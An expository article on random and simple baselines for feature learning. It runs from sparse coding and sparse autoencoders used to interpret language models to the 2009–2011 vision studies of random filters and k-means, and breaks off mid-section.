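# Random and simple baselines for learned features, from 2009 vision networks to sparse autoencoders

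## Learned features, sparse codes and the baselines that test them

In feature learning, an algorithm uses data to find quantities for describing its inputs, instead of an engineer choosing them. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as an edge at some angle in a photograph or the fact that a passage is in Korean. The word also refers to the direction or function that captures the property. The right features of a photograph or a sentence aren't known, so researchers judge a feature learner indirectly, for example by how closely it rebuilds the data or how well a classifier does with its features. A baseline is a second system scored the same way for comparison. A random baseline has random, untrained values in all or part of the system. A simple baseline is a well-known method that does the same task with little compute. Between 2009 and 2011, vision researchers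 found that random filters and plain clustering came close to learned features or beat them. From 2025 onward, others ran similar tests on sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting language models, and often got similar results.

### Sparse coding

Sparse coding reconstructs each input as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a shared set called the dictionary. The weights form the code, which is sparse if most of them are zero. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* applied this method to patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. They adjusted 192 dictionary vectors to reconstruct the patches with little error and few active weights. The objective did not specify edges, but most of the vectors became small, localized edges, each with an orientation and a scale, similar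 to the patterns that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to.

Lee, Battle and colleagues, in *Efficient sparse coding algorithms* (2006), state the objective in a convenient form. For inputs $x^{(i)}$, codes $z^{(i)}$ and a dictionary $D$ with columns $d_j$ it is, up to constants,

$$\min_{D,\,z}\ \sum_i \Big( \|x^{(i)} - D z^{(i)}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z^{(i)}\|_1 \Big) \quad \text{subject to } \|d_j\|_2^2 \le c \text{ for every } j.$$

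The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the code, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. The length of the dictionary vectors is bounded because otherwise one could repeatedly double every vector and halve every weight, which would halve the penalty each time without changing the reconstruction. Finding the best codes for a fixed dictionary is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Finding the best dictionary for fixed codes is also convex, but finding both at once is not, so Lee and colleagues alternated between them.

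A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more vectors than the input has entries. An input then usually has infinitely many exact codes, and the penalty selects among them.

### The sparse autoencoder

An encoder is the rule that turns an input into feature values. In sparse coding this rule is itself an optimization, which has to run afresh for every input. A sparse autoencoder puts a single neural network layer in its place. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

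$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, the vectors $b$ are learned offsets, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The columns of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary vectors, one per latent. Training minimizes the same sum as before, squared error plus λ times the L1 norm of $z$. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. With a ReLU encoder, one can adjust L0 only indirectly, by trying different values of λ. Gao and colleagues instead used a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty and L0 is $k$.

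A small example has inputs with two entries and three dictionary vectors, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder weights equal the dictionary vectors, and the offsets are zero. For the input (3.08, 3.94), the encoder computes the dot products 3.08, 3.94 and 5.00. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the last, so the code is (0, 0, 5) and the reconstruction is $5 d_3 = (3, 4)$. The squared error is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01. The code (3.08, 3.94, 0) would reconstruct the input exactly, but with two active latents. At λ = 1, its value under the sparse coding objective, which is to be minimized, is 7.02, higher than the 5.01 for the code with one active latent.

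Even in this example, the L1 penalty shrinks the active latent and favors a reconstruction that falls short of the input. Lowering the latent from 5 to 4.5 raises the squared error to 0.26 but reduces the total loss to its minimum of 4.76. A ReLU encoder with offsets of −4, −4 and −0.5 produces exactly this code. Gao and colleagues count this shrinkage among the reasons to prefer TopK.

To compare reconstructions across datasets, researchers report explained variance:

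$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}\,x\|_2^2}.$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always outputting the mean input. If the example also includes a second input, (2, 0), TopK gives that input the code (2, 0, 0) and reconstructs it exactly, so the average squared error over the two inputs is 0.005. The mean of the inputs is (2.54, 1.97), and each lies at a squared distance of 4.17 from it, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.005/4.17, or 0.999.

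### Activations and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at one layer and one token are the activations that researchers most often feed to a sparse autoencoder. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers.

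Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature gets its own direction and the directions are only almost at right angles. An active feature then looks like faint activity in many others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, because few of them are active together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important features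 when all five were always active, and stored more as the features became rarer.

If the activations of a real language model have this form, each one is a sparse sum $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$ over unknown feature directions $f_j$. Finding those directions is then the sparse coding problem again, with activations in place of image patches. Bricken and colleagues worked on this problem for the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 vectors. They chose an autoencoder over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms partly because it could handle this much data. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations.

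Researchers hope that the learned dictionary vectors line up with the $f_j$, but training does not test this. The loss measures reconstruction error and sparsity, not how the network uses a direction, and no one has a list of the true directions to compare against. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are made of features in any deep sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

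### The usual scores

Without ground truth, researchers rely on proxies. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labels to detect a concept in a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the concept can be read linearly from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses sparse probing, which limits the classifier to a few units. If one or five of an autoencoder's latents are enough to identify, for instance, a person's profession from a biography, the autoencoder seems to have latents dedicated to that concept.

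In auto-interpretability, a language model writes a description of a latent from texts on which it is active, then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. The score measures how good the predictions are. Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations during a run, for example by adding a multiple of one dictionary vector. Of these checks, steering tests most directly whether a direction has any effect.

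### Three ways to build a baseline

One baseline replaces the trained weights of the network under study with random ones and trains a new autoencoder on the resulting activations, keeping the architecture, text and autoencoder recipe the same. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) argue that a sound metric should separate what a network learned from what the data and architecture supply without learning. If the score is nearly the same for both networks, it cannot by itself be evidence of learned computation. A similar score does not show that the latents are noise, however. Language is sparse because most words and topics turn up rarely, and Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve or even amplify this structure. An autoencoder could then be accurately describing the little that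 a random network does. Keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network, isolates what training the later layers adds, while randomizing them too tests the effect of training as a whole.

Some baselines randomize part of the feature learner and leave the network unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three such autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The first has a frozen decoder, so its dictionary vectors stay random and only the encoder trains. The second has a frozen encoder, so random weights largely determine which contexts activate each latent, while training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder. The third lets the dictionary vectors move but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. When a frozen autoencoder matches a fully trained one on a metric, a good score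 on that metric evidently does not require training the frozen part. The match is not evidence about the network, because both autoencoders have access to whatever structure the trained activations have. It also does not show that learning contributes nothing, since half of the frozen autoencoder is still trained.

The remaining option is to keep the task and replace the feature learner with something simpler, such as k-means clustering, a linear probe or a plain instruction in the prompt. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale when they checked whether single latents predict known concepts better than single channels of the residual stream. This comparison is more informative about whether a method is worth using than about whether its features are real. A probe trained on labels for a concept may well beat sparse autoencoder latents on that concept, but the autoencoder's appeal is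 that it might find concepts nobody thought to label. How much it matters that a simpler method does better therefore depends on what the feature learner was meant to do.

### Scores without a null model

A null model is a system known to lack the property under test, and its score is the baseline for judging other systems. That score can be surprisingly high. In the example with the inputs (3.08, 3.94) and (2, 0), suppose someone chooses a dictionary containing only the vector (0.8, 0.6) before seeing any data. With the dot product as encoder, its explained variance is 0.62. On its own, that score looks like partial success at learning, although no learning took place. The vector (1, 0) would have scored −0.86, which is worse than always predicting the mean, so the baseline needs more than one random draw.

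Olshausen and Field already had a random baseline in 1996. They measured the kurtosis of their codes, which is zero for a bell curve and high for distributions with a sharp peak and long tails, such as those of sparse codes. Kurtosis was 7.0 with the random vectors from which training started and 20 with the learned dictionary. The random vectors scored above zero because the sparsity penalty makes codes sparse whatever the dictionary, so learning accounts only for the increase from 7.0 to 20.

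A baseline that is too weak can make poor reconstructions look good. One common score replaces a language model's activations with their reconstruction and reports how much of the damage from zeroing the activations this avoids. The largest autoencoder of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scores 98.2 percent. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even poor reconstructions score well. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 performs as well as a language model trained with 10 percent of its compute. Gao and colleagues also note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every point, but would contain no structure.

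Probing studies tend to use random guessing as their baseline, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this baseline is too weak. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper proposes a significance test that repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomized copies of the network. The p-value is one plus the number of copies that score at least as well as the real network, all divided by $B + 1$. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is just under 0.05.

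In one trial, linear probes read the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random reinitializations. Such scores can come from the embeddings. When probes predicted the latitude and longitude of place names in Pythia-160m, another small language model, the embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, and $R^2$ was still about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through layers of random weights. The trained layers scored clearly above this random baseline, so the model had learned something about geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

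Sometimes a null model reveals a flaw in the metric rather than the method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tracked scores on SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders, during training. Two of the scores measure how probes respond to switching off the latents most closely tied to a concept. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training progressed, so they would rank an untrained autoencoder above a trained one.

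## Random filters in object recognition, 2009 to 2011

Researchers in object recognition score learned features by the share of images that a classifier labels correctly from them. In the late 2000s many feature learners were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and adjust the filter weights using labeled examples. These networks did well with many labels but badly with few. *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (LeCun, 2009), a set of lecture slides, reports that a supervised convolutional network scored 29.0 percent on Caltech-101, a collection of web photographs of 101 kinds of object, with 30 labeled training images for each kind. A classifier using SIFT, a hand-designed description of local edge directions, scored 64.6 percent. Thirty images per category seemed too few to fit hundreds of thousands of weights, so researchers began to learn the filters from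 unlabeled images, often with a variant of sparse coding, and used the labels only afterward.

Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested object recognition networks with random, untrained filters in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (2009). On Caltech-101, the random filters came within three points of the best trained ones. Kavukcuoglu's doctoral thesis, *Learning Feature Hierarchies for Object Recognition* (2011), gives the design and results.

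### The operations around the filters

The networks have one or two stages, and a full stage applies four operations in a row. The first is the filter bank. From input maps $x_i$ (at the first stage, just the gray image) it computes output maps

$$y_j = g_j \tanh\Big(\sum_i k_{ij} * x_i\Big).$$

Each $k_{ij}$ is a filter of 9 by 9 weights. The star stands for convolution, which places the filter at every position and takes the weighted sum of the pixels under it. The gain $g_j$ is one number per map, and tanh maps large sums toward 1 or −1.

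Rectification then replaces each value with its absolute value, so a dark-to-light edge gives the same response as a light-to-dark edge.

Local contrast normalization then compares each value with its surroundings. For a map $j$ and a position $p$,

$$v_j(p) = x_j(p) - \sum_{i,q} w_q\, x_i(p+q), \qquad y_j(p) = \frac{v_j(p)}{\max\big(c,\ \sigma(p)\big)}, \qquad \sigma(p)^2 = \sum_{i,q} w_q\, v_i(p+q)^2 .$$

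The weights $w_q$ are Gaussian over a 9 by 9 neighborhood, and the sums run over all the maps. The first step subtracts the local average, and the second divides by the local standard deviation, which shrinks responses in high-contrast regions. The constant $c$ is the mean of σ over the image, and it keeps the division from amplifying faint noise in nearly uniform regions. Features at the same place also compete, because a strong response in one map raises the divisor for all the others.

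Pooling is the last step of the stage. In the first stage, it averages each map over windows of 10 by 10 positions, moving 5 positions at a time, so that a small shift of the object has little effect on the output. Some of the networks take the maximum over each window instead.

The first stage applies 64 filters to an image of 143 by 143 pixels and produces 64 maps of 26 by 26 values. The second stage uses 4,096 filters to produce 256 maps, each computed from 16 randomly chosen first-stage maps. Pooling reduces each of these 256 maps to 4 by 4 values, so the classifier receives 4,096 numbers per image. The classifier is a multinomial logistic regression, a linear method that outputs a probability for each class. LeCun puts the network at roughly 750,000 parameters. About 337,000 of them are filter weights, and about 418,000 belong to the classifier. A network with random filters therefore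 still trains more than half of its parameters.

### Caltech-101 with trained and untrained filters

Jarrett and colleagues set the filters in four ways. Under protocol R, the filters keep their random values and only the classifier trains. Under U, an unsupervised algorithm learns the filters from image patches, and the filters then stay fixed while the classifier trains. R+ starts from random filters and trains them together with the classifier on the labels, which is the usual way to train a convolutional network. U+ trains the same way but starts from the filters learned under U. A doubled label, such as RR or U+U+, means the network has two stages.

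The unsupervised algorithm is predictive sparse decomposition (PSD), which is sparse coding with an encoder attached. For a patch $x$, a dictionary $D$ and an encoder $C$ of the same form as the filter bank, it minimizes

$$\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 + \|z - C(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The first two terms are the sparse coding objective. The third pulls the encoder's output toward the best code. At each step the algorithm searches for the code $z$ that minimizes the sum for one patch, then adjusts $D$ and $C$ slightly to lower it further. After training, the network uses only the encoder and needs no search. On photographs the learned filters become oriented edges, like those of Olshausen and Field. PSD is closely related to the sparse autoencoders now trained on language models, since both compute the code with a single layer instead of searching for it.

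Kavukcuoglu's results for Caltech-101 follow, in percent correct. All the networks have the filter bank, and the column headings list what comes after it.

| Protocol | Rectification, normalization, average pooling | Rectification, average pooling | Normalization, max pooling | Normalization, average pooling | Average pooling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 53.3 | 31.7 | 32.1 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
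| U | 52.2 | 43.3 | 44.0 | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| R+ | 54.8 | 47.0 | 38.0 | 16.3 | 14.3 |
| U+ | 54.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| RR | 62.9 | 33.7 | 37.6 | 19.6 | 8.8 |
| UU | 63.7 | 46.7 | 56.0 | 23.1 | 9.1 |
| R+R+ | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| U+U+ | 65.5 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |

Most of these figures have an error of at most one point, and guessing would score about 1 percent. With all the operations in place, one stage of random filters scores 53.3 percent and one stage of PSD filters 52.2, a difference too small to mean much. Two stages of random filters score 62.9 percent. Learning the filters without labels adds 0.8 points to that, training everything with labels from a random start adds 1.8, and combining both kinds of training, as the best network does, adds 2.6. Adding a second stage improves the score by about 10 points whether the filters are random or not, which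 is more than any of these training gains.

The random filters score well because of the operations around them. Without normalization, the two-stage random network falls from 62.9 to 33.7 percent. With average pooling alone it falls to 8.8 percent, below the 12.1 percent of a single random stage. Two stages of PSD filters reach only 9.1 percent with average pooling alone, while the two-stage networks trained on the labels reach 29.7 and 32.0. Supervised training adds 1.8 points in the complete network and 25.8 points in the network without normalization. Unsupervised training adds 0.8 points in the complete network and 13 without normalization. A researcher who compared random and trained filters only in a network without normalization would have credited learning with a large gain, even though two fixed operations that need little computation also supply most of it.

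Rectification matters because averaging lets positive and negative responses cancel. If a filter passes over a striped patch and responds with 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the average is 0, the same as for a blank patch. The average of the absolute values is 0.5. Max pooling also avoids the cancellation, so trained networks that use it do well without rectification. Random filters with max pooling and no rectification reach only 37.6 percent, against 56.0 percent for the PSD filters, so avoiding cancellation is not enough on its own to make random filters competitive.

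The last column also suggests that supervised networks had failed earlier largely because they lacked rectification and normalization. A two-stage network with average pooling alone, trained on the labels from a random start, scores 29.7 percent, close to the 29.0 percent that had seemed to show a shortage of labels. Adding the two operations raises the score to 64.7 percent with the same 30 images per category. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) stressed them as a practical lesson, since convolutional networks had traditionally used only tanh. Slides by LeCun for a panel discussion show a similar gain in a system with 96 learned filters, where replacing the sigmoid with an absolute value raised accuracy from 16 to 51 percent.

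Changing the classifier could improve accuracy about as much as adding a second stage. With a single stage of PSD filters, a support vector machine with a spatial pyramid kernel, which compares images region by region at several scales, scored 64.0 percent, compared with 52.2 percent for logistic regression. Kavukcuoglu points out that this classifier clusters the features with k-means and then counts them by region, so it performs much of the same processing as a second stage.

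Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo had already given reason to distrust this kind of test in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (2008). Their "neuroscientist's null model", a simple imitation of the brain's first visual area (V1), was expected to fail at real-world object recognition, yet it outperformed the best recognition systems of the time on a standard test with natural photographs. They took this as evidence against the test, because such photographs do not vary position, size and viewpoint in a controlled way. A high score for random filters on Caltech-101 could therefore mean either that the filters are good or that the test is easy. LeCun's slides cite the same paper when introducing rectification and normalization.

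### More labels

Kavukcuoglu shared some of this doubt. Many objects in Caltech-101 have distinctive textures and appear in few poses, and its small training set favors clever engineering over learning. The NORB dataset is close to the opposite. It contains photographs of toys in five categories (humans, animals, airplanes, cars and trucks), with five toys per category for training and five others for testing. Each toy is photographed from 18 directions and 9 elevations under 6 kinds of lighting, which gives 972 views per toy and 4,860 training images per category.

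Kavukcuoglu trained small two-stage networks, with 8 maps in the first stage and 24 in the second, on subsets of 20 to 4,860 images per category. With few images, the network with random filters made about as many errors as the one trained with labels. As the number of images grew, the trained networks kept improving, while the error of the random one stayed high. PSD filters did clearly better than random ones, and supervised training did better than PSD. Starting the supervised training from PSD filters helped mainly below about 100 images per category. On the full set, the error was 5.5 percent when training started from PSD filters and 5.6 percent when it started from random ones.

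The fixed operations, rectification and normalization, also mattered less on NORB. Without them, the supervised network had an error of 6.9 percent on the full training set, only 1.3 points worse than with them. On Caltech-101, leaving them out had made the result 35 points worse. A good architecture can apparently make up for missing labels, but it matters less when a network has enough labels to learn to compensate for a crude one. Random filters cannot learn from labels and depend on the architecture alone, which fits their decline on NORB.

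Two years later, the NYU group returned to the question and tested a simpler alternative to unsupervised learning. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016) is a manuscript from November 2011 that the group posted online in 2016 but never published in a journal or at a conference. It tests ordinary supervised training from a random start, with an added L1 penalty on the network's output maps. The penalty pushes the network toward sparse codes without a dictionary, a reconstruction or a separate first phase.

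On Caltech-101, with the tanh filter bank and pooling over several window sizes, plain supervised training scored 65.4 percent, PSD followed by supervised training scored 66.2, and supervised training with the penalty scored 69.0. On this test, then, the penalty improved the score more than PSD did, with less computation. The best score, 70.6 percent, required a more elaborate encoder and a version of PSD that also uses the labels. With the elaborate encoder, however, the penalty brought the score only to 64.3 percent, which the manuscript attributes to trouble converging from a random start.

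The manuscript also reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images per class, where random filters did badly. A two-stage network with fixed random filters scored 47.5 percent, and supervised training of the same network raised this to 70.5. The L1 penalty reached 73.1 percent with the simpler encoder. PSD trained convolutionally (on larger image regions, so that the dictionary need not contain shifted copies of the same edge) reached 74.8 after supervised refinement, and adding labels to the convolutional training phase raised this to 77.6. Jarrett and colleagues concluded that elaborate pretraining was unnecessary unless the convolutional version proved helpful. On CIFAR-10 it did, by about 3 points over training on isolated patches. The NORB and CIFAR-10 results both suggest that the narrow gap between random and learned filters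 on Caltech-101 depended on the small number of labels.

The 2011 experiments give one reason why normalization matters so much. Jarrett and colleagues recorded the final maps that a trained two-stage network produced for a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a random image until it produced the same maps. With normalization in the network, the recovered image looked much more like the original, so the maps must have kept more information about it. This was unexpected because dividing by local contrast seems to throw information away. Recognition accuracy fell from 64.1 to 59 percent when they removed the operation. However, the experiment used learned filters, so it doesn't show whether normalization helps random filters for the same reason.

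### Why a random filter prefers a wave

Kavukcuoglu looked for the input that each unit responds to most strongly, starting from noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the unit's output after pooling. Learned filters produced a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes at some angle. Random filters look like static, but they also produced a grating, though a fainter and noisier one, so something in the stage gave them a preferred orientation.

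Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, proved a version of this for a simpler stage. A single filter $f$ of $k$ by $k$ weights slides over a region $x$ of $n$ by $n$ pixels, and the pooling unit squares all the responses and adds them up:

$$p(x) = \sum_{i,j} (f * x)_{ij}^2 .$$

Squaring removes the signs before the sum, as rectification would. The optimal input is the one that gives the largest $p$ among all inputs of length one (those whose squared pixel values add up to 1). For a filter applied at only one position, this is the filter's own pattern, so a random filter would respond best to a random-looking patch, but the same is not true of a pooling unit.

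The proof first changes the treatment of the borders. In ordinary, "valid" convolution the filter stays inside the region. In circular convolution it may run off one edge and continue at the opposite one, which is unnatural for images but makes an exact solution possible. Any image is a sum of sinusoids, which are smooth waves of stripes with a frequency (including a direction), a strength and a phase, the phase being the position of the stripes. The Fourier transform $\hat x(\omega)$ lists the strength and phase at each frequency ω. Two facts about it are enough for the argument. Circular convolution multiplies the transforms of image and filter, frequency by frequency. And the sum of squares of an image equals, up to a constant, the sum of squares of its transform. Together they give

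$$p(x) = \sum_\omega |\hat f(\omega)|^2\, s(\omega), \qquad s(\omega) = \frac{|\hat x(\omega)|^2}{n^2}, \qquad \sum_\omega s(\omega) = 1 .$$

The numbers $s(\omega)$ say how the input divides its energy among the frequencies. The output is therefore a weighted average of the filter's squared strengths, and no weighted average can exceed its largest term. The best input puts all its energy at the frequency where the filter is strongest. Back in pixels this is a single sinusoid,

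$$x[m,s] = \frac{\sqrt 2}{n} \cos\Big(\frac{2\pi m v}{n} + \frac{2\pi s h}{n} + \phi\Big),$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the pixel coordinates, $v$ and $h$ are the vertical and horizontal frequencies at which the filter is strongest, and φ is any phase whatever. (The theorem assumes that the filter's strongest component is not its average value. If it is, the best input is a uniform gray.)

The same calculation works on a row of four pixels whose ends join up. The arbitrary filter (2, −1, 0, 1) has a squared strength of 4 for a uniform input, 8 for a wave that repeats every four pixels and 4 for one that alternates from pixel to pixel. A single bright pixel, (1, 0, 0, 0), spreads its energy evenly over the frequencies and gives an output of 6. Scaled to length one, the filter's own pattern gives 6.67 and the wave (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 8, the largest value possible. Shifting the wave by one pixel,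 to (0, 1, 0, −1), also gives 8.

Both properties that Saxe and colleagues wanted to explain follow from the formula. The unit is frequency selective because even a random filter with energy at many frequencies is almost always a little stronger at one of them, and squaring enlarges the difference. It is translation invariant because moving an image changes only the phases, which do not appear in the formula. Designers of recognition systems had long built in both properties by hand, for example with Gabor filters, which are localized waves, but a pooled random filter has them without design or training.

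Real systems use valid convolution, and a second theorem shows that for a filter $f$ of width $k$ and a region of width $n$, some sinusoid of length one comes within $4k^3\|f\|^2/n$ of the largest possible output. This holds because the two kinds of convolution differ only near the borders, which matter less as the region grows. The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. The output cannot exceed $k^2\|f\|^2$, so the bound is informative only when the region is more than four times as wide as the filter. The example filters that Saxe and colleagues display are 6 pixels wide and the regions only 20. For such sizes, the evidence comes from optimal inputs computed numerically.

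The theorems also don't cover classification. To link them to it, Saxe and colleagues removed the convolution and measured how much classification accuracy fell. In the altered networks, every position had its own random filter, so the units no longer combined responses to the same pattern across positions and the Fourier argument no longer applied. The team tried 11 architectures, chosen at random from the 24 combinations of four filter sizes (4 to 16 pixels), three pooling sizes (3 to 9) and two step lengths, with several random draws of the weights for each. A linear support vector machine classified the images, which were 32-by-32-pixel grayscale versions of NORB and CIFAR-10.

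Convolution improved accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points on NORB and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, a modest effect in the direction the theory predicts. Even without convolution, the random networks did significantly better than a support vector machine on the raw pixels, which scored 72.6 percent on NORB and 28.2 percent on CIFAR-10. Frequency selectivity and translation invariance therefore explain only part of the benefit of random features. Whether the weights were drawn from a uniform, Gaussian or Laplacian distribution made no difference, as long as the distribution was centered on zero.

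### Architecture and learning

If the surrounding operations matter this much, the choice of filter size or pooling window may matter more than the choice of learning algorithm. Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009) had a similar concern about models of the visual system in *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation*. The performance of such a model depends strongly on details like the number of units per layer, the size of the pooling windows and the exponents in the normalization. Evaluating each setting takes a lot of computation, so most go untried, and when a model fails, no one can tell whether it lacks an essential idea or just has the wrong settings. Pinto and colleagues therefore screened thousands of architectures automatically, and Pinto and Cox (2011) applied this kind of large-scale search to face recognition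 in *Beyond Simple Features*. According to Saxe and colleagues, random weights did only slightly worse than pretrained ones in the 2009 screening as well. This is weaker evidence than the NYU results because it rests partly on a personal communication from James DiCarlo, a member of the 2009 team.

Saxe and colleagues then trained their own 11 architectures. They first learned the filters without labels, using topographic independent component analysis, which learns sparse features and arranges similar ones next to each other. Then they refined the whole network with labels. Training improved every architecture, but many trained networks still scored below random networks with better filter and pooling sizes. A paper that compares a new learning algorithm in one architecture with an old algorithm in another could therefore report a gain that comes entirely from the architecture.

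Architectures that did well with random weights also tended to do well after training, so random weights are useful for testing an architecture quickly. Training and evaluating one representative network took 3.6 hours on NORB and 28.1 hours on CIFAR-10, while evaluating it with random weights took 0.1 hours and 1 hour. On both datasets, the architecture that did best after training was among the three that did best with random weights. Scores can vary considerably between random draws of the weights, so the comparison should average over several draws.

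Saxe and colleagues also tried the method on a network with two stacked layers for CIFAR-10. They tested different settings for the first layer using random weights, then trained the most promising candidates. Accuracy after training rose from 70.6 percent, with settings chosen by hand from experience, to 73.1 percent. They left open whether the correlation would hold for deeper networks with more varied operations.

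Their strongest result for random weights came on the full NORB task. An architecture that had scored 96.1 percent with learned filters scored 95.2 percent with random filters and no feature learning. This was above the 94.4 percent of the supervised network of Jarrett and colleagues, but below the 97.2 percent reached with features from k-means clustering. The comparison with the learned version is inexact because the random network had 48 maps instead of 16 and used the same filters at every position, which the learned one did not. Its larger size may have partly made up for the lack of training.

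This result also qualifies the NYU finding that random filters fall behind trained ones on NORB once labels are plentiful. Kavukcuoglu's random networks had only 8 maps in the first stage and 24 in the second, and used absolute values and normalization where Saxe and colleagues used squares. With so few random filters, there is little chance that any suit the task, whereas training can adjust the few there are. This explanation is a guess, because neither group varied the number of random filters on NORB while keeping the architecture fixed, but it suggests that a random baseline should be tuned as carefully as the method it is meant to test.

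Saxe and colleagues recommended that researchers who propose a feature learner also report how its architecture performs with random weights, so that readers can separate the contribution of the architecture from that of the learning. They expected this to help good learning algorithms too, because an algorithm may look mediocre only because it lacks a good architecture. Under this rule, the main result for the learned NORB network would be its gain of 0.9 points over random weights, or about a fifth fewer errors, rather than its 96.1 percent accuracy.

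Learning still helped, and it helped more on harder images. On grayscale CIFAR-10, the best trained architecture scored 59.5 percent and the best random one 53.2 percent. Saxe and colleagues found that, within the range of sizes they tried, training was necessary to get near the top scores. In the stacked network, the chosen architecture reached 73.1 percent after training, far above the random-weight scores that guided the search.

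## K-means and random patches against sparse autoencoders, 2011

Random filters show how much an architecture achieves without learning, but not how complex the learning must be when it helps. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) compared sparse autoencoders with k-means clustering in the same image pipeline. K-means sorts data into $K$ groups by placing $K$ centers, called centroids, then repeatedly assigning each input to the nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the average of its inputs. $K$ is the only setting to tune. On CIFAR-10, k-means scored 4.5 points higher than the sparse autoencoder.

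### One pipeline for every feature learner

The pipeline begins by cutting small patches from random places in unlabeled images. A patch of 6 by 6 pixels in three colors is a vector of 108 numbers. Subtracting the patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation evens out brightness and contrast. An optional step called whitening then removes the linear correlations between pixels. Coates (2012), in *Demystifying Unsupervised Feature Learning*, a doctoral thesis that describes the same experiments more fully, gives the formula

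$$x_{\text{white}} = V \Lambda^{-1/2} V^\top (x - \mu),$$

where μ is the average patch, the columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors of the patches' covariance matrix, and Λ holds its eigenvalues. Multiplying by $V^\top$ expresses the patch in uncorrelated directions, $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ gives every direction the same variance, and $V$ turns the result back into pixels. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually almost alike, so without whitening, broad patterns of light and dark dominate the distance between two patches and fine edges hardly count.

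A feature learner then takes the patches and produces a rule that turns any patch into $K$ features. Coates and colleagues tried four. Their sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer, like those now used on language models. It differs in that its units apply a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and its penalty keeps each unit's average activation low. The sparse restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a probabilistic model with on-off hidden units and a similar penalty. The other two were k-means and Gaussian mixtures, a probabilistic relative of k-means that became too slow beyond 800 features.

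K-means finds centroids but leaves open how to turn a patch into features. The usual "hard" encoder sets the feature of the nearest centroid to 1 and all others to 0. Coates and colleagues also tried a softer one, which they call the triangle encoder:

$$f_k(x) = \max\big(0,\ \mu(z) - z_k\big), \qquad z_k = \|x - c^{(k)}\|_2 .$$

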